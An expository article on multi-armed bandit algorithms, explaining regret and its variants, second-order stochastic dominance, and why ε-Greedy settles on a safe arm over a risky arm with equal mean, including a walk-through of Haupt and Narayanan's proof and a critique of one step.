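# No-regret bandit algorithms and risk aversion: what regret guarantees leave undetermined

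## Bandit problems, regret and the meaning of a risk-averse algorithm

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a decision-maker picks one of several options and receives a random payoff from it, but does not learn what the other options would have yielded. The name comes from slot machines, once nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them does not know which pays best and can find out only by playing. Early work on the problem concerned clinical trials, where each option is a treatment and each round is a patient. Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick headlines, advertisements and search results.

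Theorists mostly judge bandit algorithms by their average payoff, but two options with the same average can differ greatly in how much their payoffs vary. For example, lever A might always pay 0 while lever B pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both average zero, so a gambler who cares only about average winnings has no reason to favour either. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) use this example in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*. They prove that ε-Greedy, one of the simplest and most widely used algorithms, pulls lever A with probability approaching one as the number of pulls grows, even though it starts without knowing the payoffs and has no rule about risk.

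### The stochastic bandit problem

An algorithm has $K$ options, or arms, and plays for $T$ rounds. Each arm $a$ has a fixed reward distribution $F_a$ with mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, all unknown to the algorithm at the start. In round $t$ it pulls an arm $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, drawn independently from that arm's distribution. The pull count $N_a(t)$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $a$ up to round $t$. The highest mean of any arm is $\mu^*$, and the gap of arm $a$ is $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$. Arms that share the highest mean are tied. For the two levers, both means and both gaps are 0. The safe arm, A, has variance 0, and the risky arm, B, has variance 1.

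Textbooks often restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) does for simplicity. Haupt and Narayanan allow any sub-Gaussian distribution, roughly one whose extreme values are no more likely than a normal distribution's. The levers' payoffs are already sub-Gaussian, and adding 1 to every payoff and halving the result puts them between 0 and 1. A then always pays ½, and B is a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. An algorithm that only compares averages behaves the same way in both versions.

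The feature that makes the problem hard is bandit feedback: the algorithm receives the reward of the arm it pulled and no information about the rest. Slivkins contrasts this with full feedback. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did, whereas a news site that shows a reader one headline never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on another. Under bandit feedback an algorithm's own choices determine what data it has, and its estimate of an arm can change only when it pulls that arm. The usual estimate is the plain average of the rewards so far,

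$$\hat\mu_a(t) = \frac{1}{N_a(t)} \sum_{s \le t,\; a_s = a} r_s .$$

A greedy algorithm, which always pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward, can get stuck on the worst arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and otherwise pay 0. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it tries the worst arm first and wins twice, that arm's estimate rises, and later pulls bring it towards 0.7. The other two estimates stay at 0.5 because the algorithm has never pulled those arms, so it may never switch. An algorithm therefore has to explore, which means pulling arms that do not currently look best in order to learn about them.

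### Three decision rules

**ε-Greedy** explores by chance. In round $t+1$ it follows the rule

$$a_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a \hat\mu_a(t) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon_{t+1},\\ \text{an arm picked uniformly at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon_{t+1}, \end{cases}$$

and breaks ties at random. It explores because every arm keeps some chance of a pull, however poor its record. The random pick can also land on the current leader, so with two arms the trailing one gets a pull with probability $\varepsilon/2$.

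The value of $\varepsilon$ must shrink, but not too fast. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that a constant $\varepsilon$ makes the total loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the algorithm keeps sampling bad arms at the same rate. They instead let $\varepsilon$ fall like $1/t$. Haupt and Narayanan require that $\varepsilon_t$ tend to zero while the sum of all the $\varepsilon_t$ is infinite. A schedule of $1/t$ meets both conditions, but the sum for $1/t^2$ is finite. The algorithm would then make about 1.6 random picks on average over an infinite run, and would be little better than the greedy rule.

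**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, uses no randomness. It adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version of Auer and colleagues, called UCB1, the algorithm first pulls every arm once and then sets

$$a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a \left( \hat\mu_a(t) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a(t)}} \right).$$

UCB1's bonus is larger for arms with fewer pulls and grows slowly for any arm left unpulled, so the algorithm never abandons an arm permanently. Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has averaged 0.5 over 90 pulls and another has averaged 0.2 over 10 pulls. Their bonuses are about 0.32 and 0.96, which bring their totals to 0.82 and 1.16, so UCB1 pulls the arm with the worse average. Slivkins explains that a high total means either that the arm has given high rewards or that the algorithm has little data on it, and both are reasons to pull it. The bonus depends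 on the pull count and the round, not on how widely the arm's rewards vary.

**Thompson sampling**, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown mean and draws from it. For rewards of 0 or 1 the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_a$ both start at 1, so that every mean between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each round then has three steps:

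1. For every arm, draw a value $\theta_a$ from Beta($\alpha_a$, $\beta_a$).
2. Pull the arm with the largest $\theta_a$.
3. Add 1 to that arm's $\alpha$ if it paid 1, or to its $\beta$ if it paid 0.

Thompson sampling explores because an arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, which sometimes produces the highest draw. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that have 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. Thompson sampling pulls these next with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities, given the data, that each arm is the best. A greedy algorithm would pull the arm with 600 successes every time. ε-Greedy would give the other two equal chances, although the arm with 400 successes is almost certainly not the best.

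The draw in step 1 is a plausible value for the arm's *mean*, not a simulated payoff. Its spread reflects uncertainty about that mean and narrows as pulls accumulate, whereas lever B's payoffs are as variable after a million pulls as before the first. This uncertainty about the mean drives exploration in both UCB1 and Thompson sampling, and it is distinct from the riskiness of the payoff.

### Regret

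Regret is the standard yardstick for all three rules. It measures how much mean reward an algorithm forgoes by not always pulling the best arm. Every pull of arm $a$ costs its gap $\Delta_a$, so the expected regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = \sum_a \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] .$$

If two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, and an algorithm pulls the worse one in 200 of 1,000 rounds, its regret is 200 × 0.1 = 20. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. The two levers have the same mean, so any sequence of pulls has zero regret.

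Haupt and Narayanan use the same name for a somewhat stricter condition, which requires that in every bandit problem the probability of pulling any inferior arm in round $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. This implies the usual condition, because $\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]/T$ is the average of those probabilities over the rounds. The reverse does not hold. Suppose an algorithm pulls the best arm in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it pulls an arm at random. Its total regret is negligible relative to $T$, but its probability of pulling an inferior arm does not go to zero.

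### Risk aversion as a preference and as a pattern of choice

In economics, risk aversion usually describes a preference between lotteries whose odds the person knows. Expected utility theory assigns a utility $u(x)$ to each payoff $x$ and ranks lotteries by their average utility. A person is risk-averse when $u$ is concave, meaning that each additional unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. If $u(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, lever A gives a utility of 0. Lever B gives 0.63 when it pays +1 and −1.72 when it pays −1, an average of −0.54. A certain loss of 0.43 has the same utility, so this person would pay up to 0.43 per pull to have lever A instead of B.

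ε-Greedy has no such function. It stores an average and a pull count for each arm, it treats a unit gained and a unit lost symmetrically, and it does not know the odds. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, observe that expected utility theory is silent about how people choose when they have neither knowledge of the odds nor beliefs about them. Their response is to look for the attitude to risk in the learning rule, that is, in the way a payoff today changes the probability of each choice tomorrow. On this approach an algorithm is risk-averse if its choices drift towards the safer option. Whether anything inside it resembles a dislike of risk is beside the point.

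For this to be a definition, "safer" needs a meaning that does not depend on one person's utility function. Both pairs of economists use second-order stochastic dominance. A distribution $F$ dominates $F'$ in this sense if

$$\int u \, dF \;\ge\; \int u \, dF' \quad \text{for every concave, non-decreasing } u,$$

with strict inequality for at least one such $u$. Put in words, no risk-averse person who likes money would choose $F'$ over $F$, and some would strictly prefer $F$. There is an equivalent test that avoids utilities altogether: for every threshold $x$, the average amount by which the payoff falls short of $x$ must be no larger under $F$ than under $F'$, and for some threshold it must be smaller. When the two means are equal, dominance says that $F'$ is $F$ with extra noise that averages zero. Lever B is lever A plus the toss of a fair coin, so A dominates B.

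A lever can have lower variance than another with the same mean without dominating it. For example, lever C pays −2 with probability 0.1 and +2/9 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 0 and its variance is about 0.44, less than half of B's. Measured from a threshold of 0, C falls short by 0.2 on average and B by 0.5, which favours C. Measured from −1, C falls short by 0.1 on average and B never does. Neither lever dominates the other, so risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about which to take. Describing ε-Greedy's tendency as a preference for low variance is therefore shorthand that is accurate for comparisons like A against B but potentially misleading for ones like B against C.

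### Risk-neutral and risk-averse algorithms

*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) gives the clearest versions of the most important definitions for bandit algorithms, and recasts the arms as two products that a platform can recommend. (The 2022 text reverses the dominance sign in one of these definitions.) All of the definitions concern the probability $P(a_t = a)$ that the algorithm pulls arm $a$ in round $t$, in the limit as $t$ grows.

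An algorithm is *risk-neutral* if, for any two arms $a$ and $a'$ with equal means,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P(a_t = a) = \lim_{t\to\infty} P(a_t = a').$$

An algorithm is *risk-averse* if, whenever two arms have equal means and $F_a$ dominates $F_{a'}$, the limiting probability of pulling $a$ is strictly larger than that of pulling $a'$. It is *perfectly risk-averse* if it pulls arm $a$ with probability approaching one in every problem where each other arm either has a lower mean than $a$ or is dominated by it. On the two levers, a risk-neutral algorithm eventually pulls A half the time, a risk-averse one more than half, and a perfectly risk-averse one almost always.

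Oyarzun and Sarin define risk aversion over a single step instead. They call a rule "monotonically risk averse" if, in every environment, the probability of choosing the safest actions is never expected to fall from one period to the next. ε-Greedy can violate this condition on the same levers where, with a suitably shrinking $\varepsilon$, it is perfectly risk-averse in the limit. Suppose it has pulled each lever once, B paid −1, and $\varepsilon$ is fixed at 0.1 for the moment. Lever A leads and has a 0.95 chance of being pulled next. With probability 0.025, though, the algorithm pulls B by chance and wins, the averages tie at 0, and A's chance drops to 0.5. In expectation, A's probability therefore falls from 0.95 to about 0.94.

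The limiting probabilities also describe many runs taken together, and may not match how any one run divides its pulls. Suppose an algorithm tosses a fair coin before the first round, then pulls A in every round if the coin lands heads and B in every round if it lands tails. It meets the condition for risk neutrality on these two levers because each lever has probability ½ in every round, but each run puts all its pulls on one lever.

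Haupt and Narayanan's definitions of risk neutrality and risk aversion compare only arms with equal means. If lever B's payoffs are raised by 0.1, B has the higher mean, and any algorithm that satisfies their no-regret condition must stop choosing A in the limit, whether or not it is risk-averse. It may keep choosing A for a very long time first.

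## What a regret guarantee measures and what it ignores

Expected regret, the sum over arms of gap times expected pull count, depends on payoffs only through their means. A regret guarantee therefore allows an algorithm to divide its pulls between arms with equal means in any way, even if one is riskier, but limits how much mean reward it can give up to stay with a safer arm.

### From lost reward to pull counts

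An algorithm that pulled the best arm in every round would earn $T\mu^*$ on average, so the expected shortfall of any other algorithm is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, get from here to the formula in two steps. The first step replaces each reward by the mean of its arm. Once the algorithm has picked arm $a_t$, the reward is a fresh draw from that arm's distribution, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so its expected value is $\mu_{a_t}$. Averaging over the arms the algorithm might pick gives $\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{a_t}]$. The second step groups the rounds by arm. Every round spent on arm $a$ adds $\Delta_a$ to the shortfall, and there are $N_a(T)$ such rounds:

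$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})\Big] = \sum_a \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

The variance of the rewards drops out in the first step, which works for any distribution with a finite mean. Two arms with the same mean are therefore interchangeable in the formula.

Pulling a tied arm adds nothing to regret, because its gap is zero. Suppose a third arm, D, joins A and B and always returns −0.5. An algorithm that pulls D 100 times in 10,000 rounds has a regret of 50, whether the other 9,900 pulls all go to A, all go to B, or split evenly. A regret guarantee therefore neither causes nor rules out ε-Greedy's risk aversion, which must come from how the algorithm uses its data.

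The formula also does not determine how much the number of pulls of each arm varies between runs, because it contains only the expected number. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats a predictable division of pulls as a separate property that low regret does not guarantee. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) proves that the two can conflict. If an algorithm's worst-case regret grows at the slowest possible rate, its pull counts must vary between runs by an amount proportional to $T$ when two arms are nearly tied.

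### The largest premium for safety

Now suppose the safe arm has the lower mean, by a gap $\Delta$, and that on average the algorithm gives it a fraction $f$ of its $T$ pulls. Those pulls cost $\Delta f T$. If regret by round $T$ is at most $B$, then

$$\Delta f T \le B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{B}{fT}.$$

The right-hand side is the largest risk premium compatible with the guarantee, where the risk premium is the mean reward a chooser gives up per pull to get the safe arm. With $T = 10{,}000$, $B = 200$ and $f = 0.9$, it is 200/9,000, or about 0.022. If the risky arm's mean reward were 0.03 higher than the safe arm's, an algorithm with this guarantee could not pull the safe arm 90% of the time, because its regret would be 270, above the bound of 200.

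For a no-regret algorithm, $B$ grows more slowly than $T$, so $B/(fT)$ falls to zero for any fixed share $f$. Such an algorithm therefore cannot keep paying a fixed risk premium in the long run. The person with utility $1 - e^{-x}$, who would pay up to 0.43 per pull to have lever A instead of lever B, can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$. If lever B's payoffs rose by 0.4, this person would still choose A every time, and the regret would be 4,000 over 10,000 rounds and 40,000 over 100,000.

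A no-regret chooser can be willing to give up some expected reward for safety in every round, if that amount shrinks over time. Suppose a chooser already knows the means and, in round $t$, takes the safe arm if its gap $\Delta$ is at most $1/\sqrt{t}$. With a gap of 0.1, this chooser takes the safe arm for the first 100 rounds and the risky arm from then on, for a total regret of 10. For a general gap, the regret over $T$ rounds is $\Delta$ times the smaller of $T$ and $1/\Delta^2$, which never exceeds $\sqrt{T}$, so the chooser is no-regret. A chooser who uses safety only to break exact ties gives up no expected reward.

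The same bound limits how long an algorithm can favor a safe arm that is worse on average. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan find that ε-Greedy can stay risk-averse for a time even when the risky arm has the higher mean. If an algorithm's regret never exceeds $2\sqrt{T}$, a safe arm whose mean is 0.1 lower can receive 90% of the pulls until about round 490, but no more than 20% by round 10,000. A guarantee that holds only in the limit does not restrict the safe arm's share of pulls at any given round.

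### Different meanings of regret

In the bandit literature, "regret" refers to several quantities, some of which depend on variance. The table compares a player who pulls lever A in all 10,000 rounds with one who always pulls lever B.

| Quantity | Definition | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised regret, against the best mean | $T\mu^* - \sum_t r_t$ | exactly 0 | mean 0, standard deviation 100 |
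| Realised regret, against the best arm in hindsight | highest total any one arm would have paid, minus $\sum_t r_t$ | mean 40, standard deviation 58 | mean 40, standard deviation 58 |
| Pseudo-regret | $\sum_a \Delta_a N_a(T)$ | exactly 0 | exactly 0 |
| Expected regret | $\sum_a \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]$ | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row distinguishes the two players. It contains the rewards themselves, so it includes all the randomness of lever B's coin. Pseudo-regret replaces each reward with its mean, which removes payoff noise, so it is random only because the pull counts are.

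Hindsight regret depends on variance, but it gives no reason to prefer A. The player on A has regret whenever B's coin would have come out ahead, and the player on B has regret whenever the coin comes out behind. Since the coin is fair, the two regrets have the same distribution. Every other way of playing the levers also has an average hindsight regret of 40, because every strategy earns zero on average. The 40 comes from the luck of the coin, however well the algorithm plays. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives this as the reason for comparing an algorithm with the best mean instead. Bounds on expected regret can grow as slowly as $\ln T$ against the best mean, but no more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ against the best outcome in hindsight.

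Texts use different names for these quantities. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) uses "pseudo-regret" for the quantity in the last row and "expected regret" for the average of the hindsight version. A reader who takes a bound from another text should check which quantity it applies to.

A high-probability bound guarantees that regret stays below some level in all but, say, 5% of runs. Most such bounds concern pseudo-regret. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) explains that bounds on pseudo-regret capture the risk of exploration without being dominated by the variance of the arms' rewards. The risk is that an unlucky run leaves the algorithm on a worse arm for a long time. It can be serious because even algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret can have heavy regret tails, as *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal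 Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) explains. On the two levers there is no worse arm, so pseudo-regret is zero in every run and a bound on it cannot favour A. A bound on the first row's realised regret would favour A, because a player on B has a realised regret above 196 in about one run in forty.

Bounds also differ in whether they refer to a particular problem. An instance-dependent bound contains the gaps of the problem at hand. For rewards between 0 and 1, the result that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove implies that UCB1's expected regret is at most

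$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a > 0} \left( \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta_a} + 2 \right).$$

With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 149. With a gap of 0.05 it is about 1,476, which is useless, because pulling the worse arm in every round would give a regret of only 500. A worst-case, or minimax, bound holds for every gap at once, but it grows faster, like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\ln T$. Neither kind of bound has a term for the spread of an algorithm's earnings. Some versions include the variance of the rewards, but only because noisier rewards take longer to learn from.

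In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent, not a probability distribution, sets every arm's reward in each round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare this to a rigged casino. The usual measure of performance is external regret, the total reward of the best single arm in hindsight minus the algorithm's own total. An algorithm that uses no randomness can have regret of at least half a unit per round, because the opponent can work out its next pull and make that arm pay nothing. Exp3, a randomised algorithm that lowers an arm's probability exponentially as its estimated losses grow, keeps expected regret below $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or about 167 for two arms over 10,000 rounds. External regret compares only totals, so it ignores how much rewards vary over time. An arm that pays ½ in every round ties with one that alternates between 0 and 1.

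### The Lai–Robbins bound and the hardest gap

Lower bounds on regret show where variance matters. In the 1950s Herbert Robbins described a procedure whose average regret goes to zero, but, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts, the smallest achievable regret remained unknown until he and Tze Leung Lai published their bound in 1985. The bound applies to "uniformly good" algorithms (also called consistent or uniformly fast convergent), whose expected pulls of each inferior arm grow more slowly than $T^\alpha$ for every $\alpha > 0$ in every problem of the class under study. This condition excludes the rule "always pull arm 1", which has zero regret when arm 1 is best and linear regret otherwise. It is also stricter than being no-regret, since an algorithm that pulls an inferior arm about $\sqrt{T}$ times is no-regret but not uniformly good.

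For a uniformly good algorithm, every inferior arm $a$ satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathcal{K}_a},$$

where $\mathcal{K}_a$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's distribution $F_a$ and any distribution in the class with a mean above $\mu^*$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(F, F')$ is the average evidence that one draw from $F$ provides against the hypothesis that it came from $F'$, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. The constant $\mathcal{K}_a$ is therefore small when a slightly different arm, hard to distinguish from $a$, would be the best one.

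Garivier and colleagues prove the bound by comparing two problems:

1. Change only arm $a$, giving it a distribution $F'_a$ with a mean above $\mu^*$. In the altered problem $a$ is the best arm.
2. The algorithm can react to the change only through rewards from arm $a$. Its pulls supply evidence worth $\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \cdot \mathrm{KL}(F_a, F'_a)$ on average. This must be at least the divergence between two coins whose chances of heads equal the share of pulls that arm $a$ gets in the original problem and its share in the altered one.
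3. A uniformly good algorithm gives $a$ a share close to 0 in the original problem and, in the altered one, all but fewer than $T^\alpha$ of the pulls. The divergence between two such coins is at least about $(1-\alpha)\ln T$. Dividing by $\mathrm{KL}(F_a, F'_a)$, letting $\alpha$ go to zero and choosing the $F'_a$ closest to $F_a$ gives the bound.

For normally distributed rewards with known variances, $\mathcal{K}_a = \Delta_a^2/(2\sigma_a^2)$, so the algorithm has to pull the inferior arm about $2\sigma_a^2 \ln T/\Delta_a^2$ times. With a gap of 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,842 pulls and a regret of 184. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples both figures. Variance raises regret only because noisy rewards take longer to average out. The formula includes only the inferior arm's variance, so a noisy best arm adds nothing to the bound.

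The theorem covers only inferior arms, but the same inequality also constrains tied ones. Suppose a uniformly good algorithm gives lever B a vanishing share of its pulls. A coin with a slightly higher chance of +1 would make B the best arm, and its divergence from the fair coin can be arbitrarily small. The number of pulls of B must therefore grow faster than any multiple of $\ln T$. So a uniformly good algorithm can let the risky arm's share go to zero, as perfect risk aversion requires, provided its total pulls of that arm grow this fast.

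The bound also holds only in the limit, and it may not apply until the horizon is very long. With a gap of 0.02, the formula gives about 46,000 pulls of the inferior arm in 10,000 rounds, which is impossible. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on six arms with success rates from 0.005 to 0.05, averaging over 500 runs. Regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed below the asymptotic lower bound unless the horizon was extremely long. They also prove that the early phase is unavoidable. If an algorithm always gives the best arm at least an even share of the pulls, it must give every arm at least half an even share as long as $T \le 1/(8\mathcal{K}_a)$. For two normal arms with a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, that phase lasts 625 rounds, during which each arm receives at least a quarter of the pulls.

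Which gap is worst for an algorithm depends on the horizon. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, explain that it takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ samples to tell apart two means that differ by $\Delta$, so gaps of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ are the hardest. Take 10,000 rounds and normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1:

- With a gap of 0.001 the arms are impossible to tell apart, but even pulling the wrong one every time costs only 10.
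- With a gap of 0.5 mistakes are expensive, but a few dozen pulls expose the worse arm, and the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 37.
- With a gap of 0.02, after 5,000 pulls of each arm the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.02, as large as the gap itself. An even split then costs 100.

Garivier and colleagues restate a theorem that, with $K$ arms, $T \ge K$ rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, every algorithm has a regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ on some problem. The difficult problems in the proof consist of nearly identical coins. The best algorithms match this bound up to a constant factor.

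If worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the ceiling $B/(fT)$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, about the size of the smallest gaps that $T$ rounds of data can reveal. The premium of 0.022 calculated earlier is an example. An algorithm with such a guarantee can give up expected reward for safety only on about the scale at which it might pick the worse arm by mistake, so its total regret would not show which it had done.

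### Spread in total and in average reward

Over 10,000 rounds, lever A pays exactly 0 in total. Lever B's total also averages 0, but each round adds 1 to its variance, so the total has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. A player who always pulls B loses more than 100 in about one run in six.

Most algorithms pull both levers and choose according to past results. The calculation changes little, because whatever happened before, the next reward's deviation from its mean averages zero. The deviations in different rounds are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add up. When all arms are tied,

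$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big) = \sum_a \sigma_a^2\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

This is the regret formula with variances in place of gaps. For the two levers, it equals the expected number of pulls of B, so an algorithm that splits its pulls evenly has a total reward with a standard deviation of about 71. Both gaps are zero, so the split does not affect regret.

The standard defence of judging algorithms by means is the law of large numbers. The average reward per pull of lever B has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and goes to zero. If lever B's payoffs rise by 0.1, the expected lead of a player who always pulls B over one who always pulls A grows faster than the lead's standard deviation. After 100 rounds, the player on B is behind in about 14% of runs. After 10,000 rounds, the expected lead is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and the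 player on B is practically certain to be ahead. Someone who would decline a single pull of the improved lever could reasonably accept 10,000 of them.

This argument is good when one party collects the whole total and can absorb the fluctuations along the way, as a website counting clicks over millions of visits nearly can. It is weaker when the levers are exactly tied, because no lead accumulates and the spread of the total keeps growing, from 10 after 100 rounds to 100 after 10,000. Even then, the spread becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds.

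The defence fails when each round affects a different person. Suppose the levers are treatments and the reward is a patient's recovery on a scale from 0 to 1. A gives every patient half a recovery, while B cures each patient with probability ½ and otherwise does nothing. Over 10,000 patients, the average recovery under B will be within about 0.01 of ½ in 95% of trials, yet about 5,000 patients will get no benefit. The law of large numbers applies to the average recovery, which no patient under B receives. Someone who adds up recoveries would be indifferent between the treatments, but someone who gives priority to the worst off would prefer A.

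Several papers on fairness start from this setting, in which every round is a new person. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) objects that low average regret does not guarantee fair outcomes across rounds. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm can have asymptotically optimal average regret even if a sizeable fraction of its first users received an expected reward of zero. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, points out that a clinical trial happens once, so an average over hypothetical repetitions does not describe what its patients experience.

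These papers address the problem by replacing the arithmetic mean over rounds with one that gives low values more weight, such as the geometric mean. If half the patients receive a treatment with a mean of 0.9 and half one with a mean of 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. This penalises an algorithm for giving some patients worse treatments while it explores. It does not penalise payoff risk, however, because it is calculated from the treatments' means, not the patients' results. Treatments A and B both have a mean of ½, so any mixture of them has a geometric mean of ½ and zero Nash regret, which is regret measured with the geometric mean.

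The law of large numbers also doesn't help if losses can end the process before the average settles. A gambler who starts with 50 units and must stop at zero has about a 62% chance of running out within 10,000 pulls of the original lever B and no chance of running out on lever A, yet expected regret is zero for both.

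## Why ε-Greedy settles on the safe arm

Every division of pulls between levers A and B has zero regret, so ε-Greedy must end up on lever A because of how it collects data. Lever A's average is 0 after the first pull and never changes, while lever B's average moves with luck. When B's average is above 0, the algorithm pulls B in almost every round, so a lucky average soon falls back. But when B's average is below 0, the algorithm pulls B only when it explores at random, so an unlucky average can last a long time and keep the algorithm on A.

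### The theorem

Theorem 1 in the January 2026 version of Haupt and Narayanan's article has three conditions:

- The exploration rate $\varepsilon_t$ tends to zero, while the sum of all the $\varepsilon_t$ is infinite.
- One of the arms with the highest mean always pays the same amount.
- Every other arm has a continuous reward distribution that is symmetric about its mean.

Under these conditions ε-Greedy is perfectly risk-averse, meaning that the probability that it pulls the constant arm tends to one. The theorem also requires the constant arm's reward to be exactly 0, but this loses no generality, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the ranking of the averages.

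Lever B pays only +1 or −1, so its distribution is not continuous. *Risk aversion in learning algorithms and recommendation systems* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the work, proves the result for these two levers. The 2026 proof uses continuity and symmetry at a single point, and the fact it needs there also holds for payoffs of ±1. The abstract of Haupt and Narayanan's 2024 journal article states the result for "a wide range of conditions", but the evidence for some of that range comes from simulations.

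### Why the conditions on ε give no regret

When the exploration rate tends to zero, random pulls of inferior arms become rare. If the rates over time also sum to infinity, the algorithm randomly pulls every arm infinitely often, so each arm's average reward converges to its mean and the chance that an inferior arm has the highest average goes to zero. Haupt and Narayanan make this precise with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average lies far from its mean.

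The sum for $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ is infinite but grows very slowly. With two arms, this schedule gives each arm about 5 random pulls in 10,000 rounds and about 7 in a million. The schedule $1/\sqrt{t}$ gives each arm about 99 in 10,000 rounds.

Neither condition is the source of the risk aversion, which appears even if the algorithm never explores. In that case, while lever B leads, its total is a random walk with steps of ±1, which eventually reaches −1 with probability one. From then on the algorithm pulls only lever A. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) shows more generally that a greedy rule cannot switch forever between arms with the same mean. Exploration gives lever B occasional chances to recover, so the proof has to show that these chances become too rare to matter.

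### The proof

Haupt and Narayanan's argument has four steps.

1. **Reduce the problem to two arms.** Inferior arms drop out because the algorithm is no-regret. If the probability of pulling each risky arm goes to zero when it faces the safe arm alone, the sum of these probabilities over finitely many risky arms goes to zero too. Subtracting the safe arm's payoff from every reward makes the safe arm pay 0.

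2. **Follow the total of the risky arm's rewards.** Call it $X_t$. The safe arm's average is always 0, so the risky arm leads exactly when $X_t$ is positive. In each round the total either stays where it is or moves by a fresh reward from the risky arm, and the probability that it moves is

$$P(\text{move}) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon_t/2 & \text{if } X_t > 0,\\ 1/2 & \text{if } X_t = 0,\\ \varepsilon_t/2 & \text{if } X_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

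3. **Show that the last crossing of zero recedes into the past.** Since the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$ is infinite, the total never stops moving for good. It spreads over an ever wider range, so the chance of finding it near zero vanishes. A total far from zero is unlikely to have crossed zero within the last 100 rounds, or within any other fixed number.

4. **Bound the chance that the total is positive.** If the risky arm leads now, its total has been positive in every round since the last crossing, and it has moved in nearly all of them. A random walk with continuous, symmetric steps stays positive for $n$ steps with probability of about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, which is 0.056 for 100 steps and 0.0056 for 10,000. As the last crossing recedes, this probability goes to zero.

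Haupt and Narayanan call the process in step 2 the advantage walk. Its similarity to a random walk makes ε-Greedy tractable. The walk also shows that ε-Greedy differs from risk aversion in the economist's sense, because only the sign of $X_t$ affects the next choice and the size of the stakes is irrelevant. If lever B paid ±100 instead of ±1, ε-Greedy would choose it with the same probability in each round as before. The person with utility $1-e^{-x}$, by contrast, would pay up to 0.43 per pull to avoid stakes of 1 and about 99 per pull to avoid stakes of 100.

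Step 4 has a gap. It uses $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, which is the probability that a walk leaving zero stays above it for $n$ steps. The proof requires the probability that the walk is above zero *given* that it has not crossed for $n$ rounds, and a walk can also avoid crossing by staying below. Suppose $\varepsilon_t$ is always 1, so that the algorithm picks a lever at random in every round. The total then moves in half the rounds on average, whether it is above or below zero, and by symmetry the probability that lever B leads tends to ½. Steps 3 and 4 don't depend on $\varepsilon_t$ being small, so they would wrongly give a probability of zero in this case.

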